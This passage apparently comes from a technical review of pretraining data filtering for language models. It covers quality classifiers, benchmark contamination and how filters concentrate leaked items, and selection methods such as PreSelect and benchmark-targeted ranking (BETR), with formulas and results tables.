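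*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for seven-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without filtering by the DataComp-LM classifier. Filtering raised the average over ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8 percent. Four tests of school and academic knowledge account for all of the gain. MMLU rose by 8.5 points, ARC-Easy by 3.6, ARC-Challenge by 3.0 and SciQ by 1.4. The other six, which cover everyday reasoning, word prediction and factual questions, changed by −1.2 to +0.7 points and fell slightly on average. The same filter might have shown no gain on a different set of ten benchmarks.

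A more favourable explanation for this pattern is that the facts exams cover may be concentrated in a small number of explanatory pages, which a filter can find, while almost any text teaches everyday language. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest this after testing their own filter. On one pool, it let a model match unfiltered training on ARC-Easy with about a tenth of the compute, but the model needed more than half to do so on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to.

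*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures resemblance by word frequency alone. If $Q(w)$ is the share of a benchmark's words that are $w$, and $P(w)$ is the same share in the training text, the measure is

$$\mathrm{UCE}(Q,P)=-\sum_{w}Q(w)\log P(w)$$

Word overlap between a benchmark and a training dataset can be measured by the benchmark's average surprise for a model that knows only how common each word was in the training text. A low value means that the two collections use similar words about equally often. Researchers trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from C4, the DataComp-LM dataset or FineWeb-Edu. On all eight benchmarks in this comparison, ranking the datasets by word overlap gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. FineWeb-Edu led on four tests of science and general knowledge, and the DataComp-LM dataset led on two tests of everyday situations.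 C4, which its makers cleaned with rules rather than a quality classifier, led on HellaSwag and PIQA. This comparison can't show that word overlap caused the differences in accuracy, because the datasets also differ in subject and style.

### How a filter concentrates leaked questions

Training data sometimes contains benchmark questions or answers, which is called contamination. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English language models, tested how quality classifiers treat such leaks. They wrote out 35 benchmark items as separate documents, each with its question, any answer choices and the solution. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from the school arithmetic test GSM8K, and ten from GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. They mixed these documents with 99,965 pages from FineWeb and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

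The DataComp-LM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked benchmark items highly, though less consistently. The classifier that Godey and colleagues built for their own models did not favour the benchmark items much.

A high rank matters because a strict cutoff discards most of the other text. Suppose leaked items make up a share $q$ of the pool's documents, the filter keeps a fraction $f$ of all documents, and a fraction $a$ of the leaked items survive. Their share of the filtered data is

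$$q'=\frac{a\,q}{f}$$

If a filter keeps 5 percent of the pool and every leaked item survives, then $a=1$ and $f=0.05$, so $q'=20q$. Leaked items appear about twenty times as often in each batch of training text, although the filter has added no copies. For example, if a question appears once in a pool of 2.8 trillion tokens, a training set of 140 billion tokens drawn at random has about a 5 percent chance of including it. A training set made of the top 5 percent of the pool, which is the same size, will almost certainly include it. At the 10 percent cutoff that Li and colleagues used, the increase would be at most tenfold.

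The experiment probably exaggerates what happens to real leaks. On the web, a leaked question often shares its page with menus, comments and other material, which could lower its score. Godey and colleagues also tested only 35 items and didn't train models to see whether the extra exposure raised benchmark scores.

They designed the experiment to explain a difference between two open models. They searched for MMLU questions word for word and found 24 percent of them in the training text of OLMo 2, which includes the DataComp-LM dataset, and 1 percent in that of OLMo 1. The two mixtures may differ in other ways that matter, and some matches mean little, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" could turn up almost anywhere.

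It is also unclear how much the models gained from these matches. All ten models that Godey and colleagues tested scored 3.8 to 8.5 points higher on the matched questions than on the others. OLMo 2's gap was 6.2 points, the same as that of a Gaperon model trained on a different mixture. If memorised copies in OLMo 2's own data were the main cause, its gap should have been unusually large. The matched questions may be easier, or all the models may have been trained on the same web pages containing them.

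The filter for the Gaperon models' training data was designed not to select for exam-like text. It learned from a large model's ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, with no emphasis on education. The models scored poorly on benchmarks, but when another language model judged their continuations of ordinary text, the main versions tended to beat competing models in French and English. This is some evidence that benchmarks miss a kind of quality, but a language model's preferences shaped both the filter and the judgments. The filter may not be the reason for the low benchmark scores. In an early test, 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the filter's top 10 percent of pages did about as well on five benchmarks as those trained on FineWeb-Edu, and Godey and colleagues acknowledge that choices in their training code may have hurt the final models.

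### Taking the leaked text out

To test for contamination, Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages that contained the text of an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching strings. For MMLU they matched only the last sentence of each question, which catches more leaks but also flags uncontaminated pages. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on the cleaned data for 280 billion tokens. It scored 52.7 percent on MMLU and 78.4 percent on HellaSwag, compared with 51.8 and 77.9 percent for the model trained on the original data.

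Neither score fell, so exact copies of these tests probably explain little of the dataset's success. This result doesn't rule out paraphrased questions, which a search for matching strings would miss, or copies of the other benchmarks. The search by Li and colleagues flagged 0.007 percent of samples in DCLM-Baseline, 0.009 percent in FineWeb-Edu and 0.001 percent in a version of Dolma. The Gaperon experiment would predict higher rates in the first two, though false matches probably make all three rates too high.

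These tiny percentages are compatible with the 24 percent for OLMo 2. They are the share of training samples that contain a benchmark question, whereas the 24 percent is the share of benchmark questions that appear anywhere in the training text. A question counts as found even if it appears only once in trillions of tokens.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* checks up to a million documents from each of four datasets for 13-word sequences that also occur in any of 12 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of benchmark items with at least one match.

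| Dataset | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | Highest of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | 3.07 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.25 | 4.91 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| C4 | 3.14 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| OpenWebText | 5.35 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.06 |

Matches were rare for nine of the benchmarks. BoolQ's matches are less worrying than they look, because the test supplies a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it, so having seen the passage in training doesn't give away the answer. For SciQ and MMLU, FineWeb-Edu has both the most matches and the highest scores, and the audit can't rule out some benefit from leaks. The DataComp-LM dataset has less than three times as many matches as C4 for either benchmark, but C4 comes from an older crawl, so it isn't a clean control. A million documents is also a small sample of any of these datasets except OpenWebText.

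The same paper tests more directly whether text that resembles a benchmark without copying it can raise scores. The researchers ranked documents in the DataComp-LM dataset by how much each improved the word overlap with seven benchmarks, and kept the best 20 percent. A 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on this selection scored 4.1 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on random documents. The gain was still 3.4 points when they first removed every document that the 13-word search had flagged, so most of it came from text that used the benchmarks' vocabulary without containing their questions. On four benchmarks not used in the ranking, keeping a smaller share of the documents had no consistent effect.

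### Learning from other models' results

A developer who compares filters by benchmark accuracy could also include it in the filter's score. Some recent filters do this by combining a public model's loss on a piece of text with the model's benchmark accuracy, both of which anyone can measure.

Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, collected 90 public models and measured each one's loss on pages from 9,841 websites. For each website, they checked whether the models that found its text easier to predict were also the ones that did better on a target benchmark. With $y_k$ as the benchmark error of model $k$ and $x_{k,j}$ as its loss on website $j$, the score of the website is

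$$\gamma_j=\sum_{k\neq l}\operatorname{sign}(y_k-y_l)\,\bigl(\operatorname{rank}_j(x_{k,j})-\operatorname{rank}_j(x_{l,j})\bigr)$$

where $\operatorname{rank}_j$ is a model's position when the models are in order of loss on that website. The score is high if models with more errors also tend to have higher losses there. Because it uses ranks, a few extreme losses can't dominate it.

The theory behind this method assumes that benchmark error rises with a weighted sum of a model's losses on the websites. If all the weights are positive, a developer can use them as sampling proportions. The training loss then equals the same weighted sum, so lowering it also lowers the predicted benchmark error. In practice, some estimated weights are negative and no website has unlimited text. Thrush and colleagues therefore took all the text from the highest-scoring website, then the next, until they had enough.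 They trained a fastText classifier to distinguish pages on the chosen websites from other pages, and used it to select individual pages. Nobody chose examples of good writing, and the final filtering step takes no more compute than any other fastText filter.

They first tested models of 160 million parameters on eight benchmarks, four in English and four translations of a word-prediction test. They ranked seven methods on each benchmark, with 1 as the best. Their filter had an average rank of 1.75. The standard DataComp-LM filter averaged 3.75, but it keeps only English and so had little chance of doing well on the translated tests. When they combined the DataComp-LM classifier with a filter for the language of each test, the combination averaged 1.375 and narrowly beat their filter. In later preregistered experiments with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their filter beat the DataComp-LM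 classifier on CORE when both selected from the raw pool, and its advantage grew with model size. It gave no benefit on a pool that had already been extensively filtered.

The method in *Predictive Data Selection*, called PreSelect, scores individual documents and uses far fewer models. Its researchers took six Llama models, ordered them from worst to best by their average on 12 benchmarks, and measured each model's loss per character on 900,000 sampled documents. If $C_i$ is the loss of model $i$ in that order, the document's score is

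$$S=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1[C_i>C_j],\qquad Z=\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

With six models there are 15 pairs, and a document's score is the share of pairs in which the better model has the lower loss on the document. A document scores 1 if its losses rank all six models correctly, and should score around 0.5 if its losses are unrelated to ability. The researchers trained a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring documents as positive examples and about 200,000 of the lowest-scoring as negatives.

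The PreSelect researchers compared the filters by training one-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens. Each filter kept 10 percent of a pool already cleaned by rules. The average score over seven tasks was 28.1 percent for random text, 29.1 for a filter that kept low-perplexity text, 31.2 for the DataComp-LM classifier and 33.4 for PreSelect. The filter from Thrush and colleagues reached only 29.3. The PreSelect researchers think this is because it selects whole websites, which mix good and bad pages, and relies on many unrelated model families, whose benchmark scores vary with the wording of the prompt. With three-billion-parameter models, PreSelect beat the DataComp-LM classifier by 1.7 points.

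Benchmarks influence PreSelect only through the order of six models, which carries far less information than thousands of test questions. Its gains are therefore less likely to come from choosing text that resembles the tests. It also picks text that few people would have put in a reference set. Wikipedia made up 3.1 percent of the selected text, against 0.4 percent of a random sample, but the share of several fan-fiction and erotic-story sites also rose. Since the six models come from one family and range from 7 to 65 billion parameters, their order probably depends a lot on size. If so, PreSelect favours text that larger models predict better than smaller ones do, much as *ScalingFilter* does with two versions of GPT-2.

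### Aiming at the tests directly

Mizrahi and colleagues went further and used the benchmark questions themselves as the target. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, doesn't use model losses. They computed embeddings of 10 million sampled web documents and of more than 14,000 benchmark examples, mostly from the benchmarks' training questions. Each example then ranked all the documents by similarity to itself. If example $i$ gives document $j$ the rank $r_{ij}$, the document's score depends on its best rank:

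$$S_j=\max_i\,v(r_{ij})$$

where $v$ gives a larger value to a better rank. A page about plumbing can therefore score highly by being close to one question about pipes, even if it is unlike every other question. Scoring by average similarity to all the examples worked much worse, with an average of 58.2 percent on the ten benchmarks against 62.2. The researchers then trained a fastText classifier to tell the top 10 percent of the sampled documents from the rest, and ran it over the whole pool.

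The two targets were the ten standard benchmarks and 39 others. The table shows average scores for seven-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each filter kept 10 percent of the pool's tokens.

| Filter | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | not stated |
| DataComp-LM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |

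At compute budgets from $10^{19}$ to $10^{22}$ operations, when it targeted the ten benchmarks, BETR needed about 55 percent as much compute as the DataComp-LM classifier to reach the same average score on them. Leaked test questions don't explain this advantage, because targeting the benchmarks' training questions gave almost the same result as targeting their test questions (62.3 and 62.4 percent), and removing overlaps with the test questions from the pool lowered the average by only 0.2 points.

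### Fair target or narrow one

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that every filter has a target. Li and colleagues tried several reference sets and kept the one that gave the best benchmark scores, so benchmarks also shaped their classifier, though more slowly. Stating the target makes it easier for others to criticise and replaces vague ideas of quality with tasks that people considered worth testing. A model that answers more science questions because it has read more explanations of school science has gained real knowledge, provided it hasn't seen the benchmark's answers.

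The best support for this view is that selecting data for one set of benchmarks can raise scores on another. When BETR targeted the 39 benchmarks, it did as well as the DataComp-LM classifier on the ten standard ones, which played no part in the selection. Targeting one to five of the 39 didn't help much, but adding targets beyond five steadily raised scores on the ten. A varied enough set of benchmarks may therefore be a reasonable proxy for general usefulness.

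The argument against aiming a filter at benchmarks is that the model gets better at those benchmarks and worse at other things. Mizrahi and colleagues aimed BETR at one benchmark at a time and trained seven-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens. The model scored 53.0 percent on MMLU when MMLU was the target and 28.7 percent when HellaSwag was. Guessing would score 25 percent. Aiming BETR at all ten benchmarks avoided such extremes but still gave the lowest score in the table on the 39 others. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports a similar tradeoff in separate experiments, in which aiming BETR at seven benchmarks raised their average but lowered the average on four others.

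The table isn't a fair test of how narrow each filter is. The 39 benchmarks come from the DataComp-LM suite, which Li and colleagues used while choosing their reference set, so their classifier had an advantage. The BETR filter aimed at those 39 used all their available examples, leaving none for testing. Neither score shows how well a filter does on unfamiliar tasks. A better comparison would use benchmarks written after all the filters were finished and include a model trained on unfiltered text. It would also test the models after fine-tuning, which Mizrahi and colleagues did not do, because a gap between pretrained models might close or widen when developers teach them to follow instructions.

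A narrow target may do less harm as models grow, because larger models seem to do best with a larger share of the pool. On a second pool, Mizrahi and colleagues found that keeping the top 3 percent of tokens worked best at $10^{20}$ operations and the top 30 percent at $10^{23}$. They fitted the best percentage with the formula $4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$, where $C$ is the number of operations. The formula reaches 100 percent at about $4\times10^{25}$ operations, where filtering would stop helping. That is far outside the range they tested, and they warn that the formula may fail there. Reflection saw the same trend when choosing a cutoff for Beam. A large model that uses a third of the pool will train on plenty of text that looks nothing like a benchmark, whichever tests the developer had in mind.
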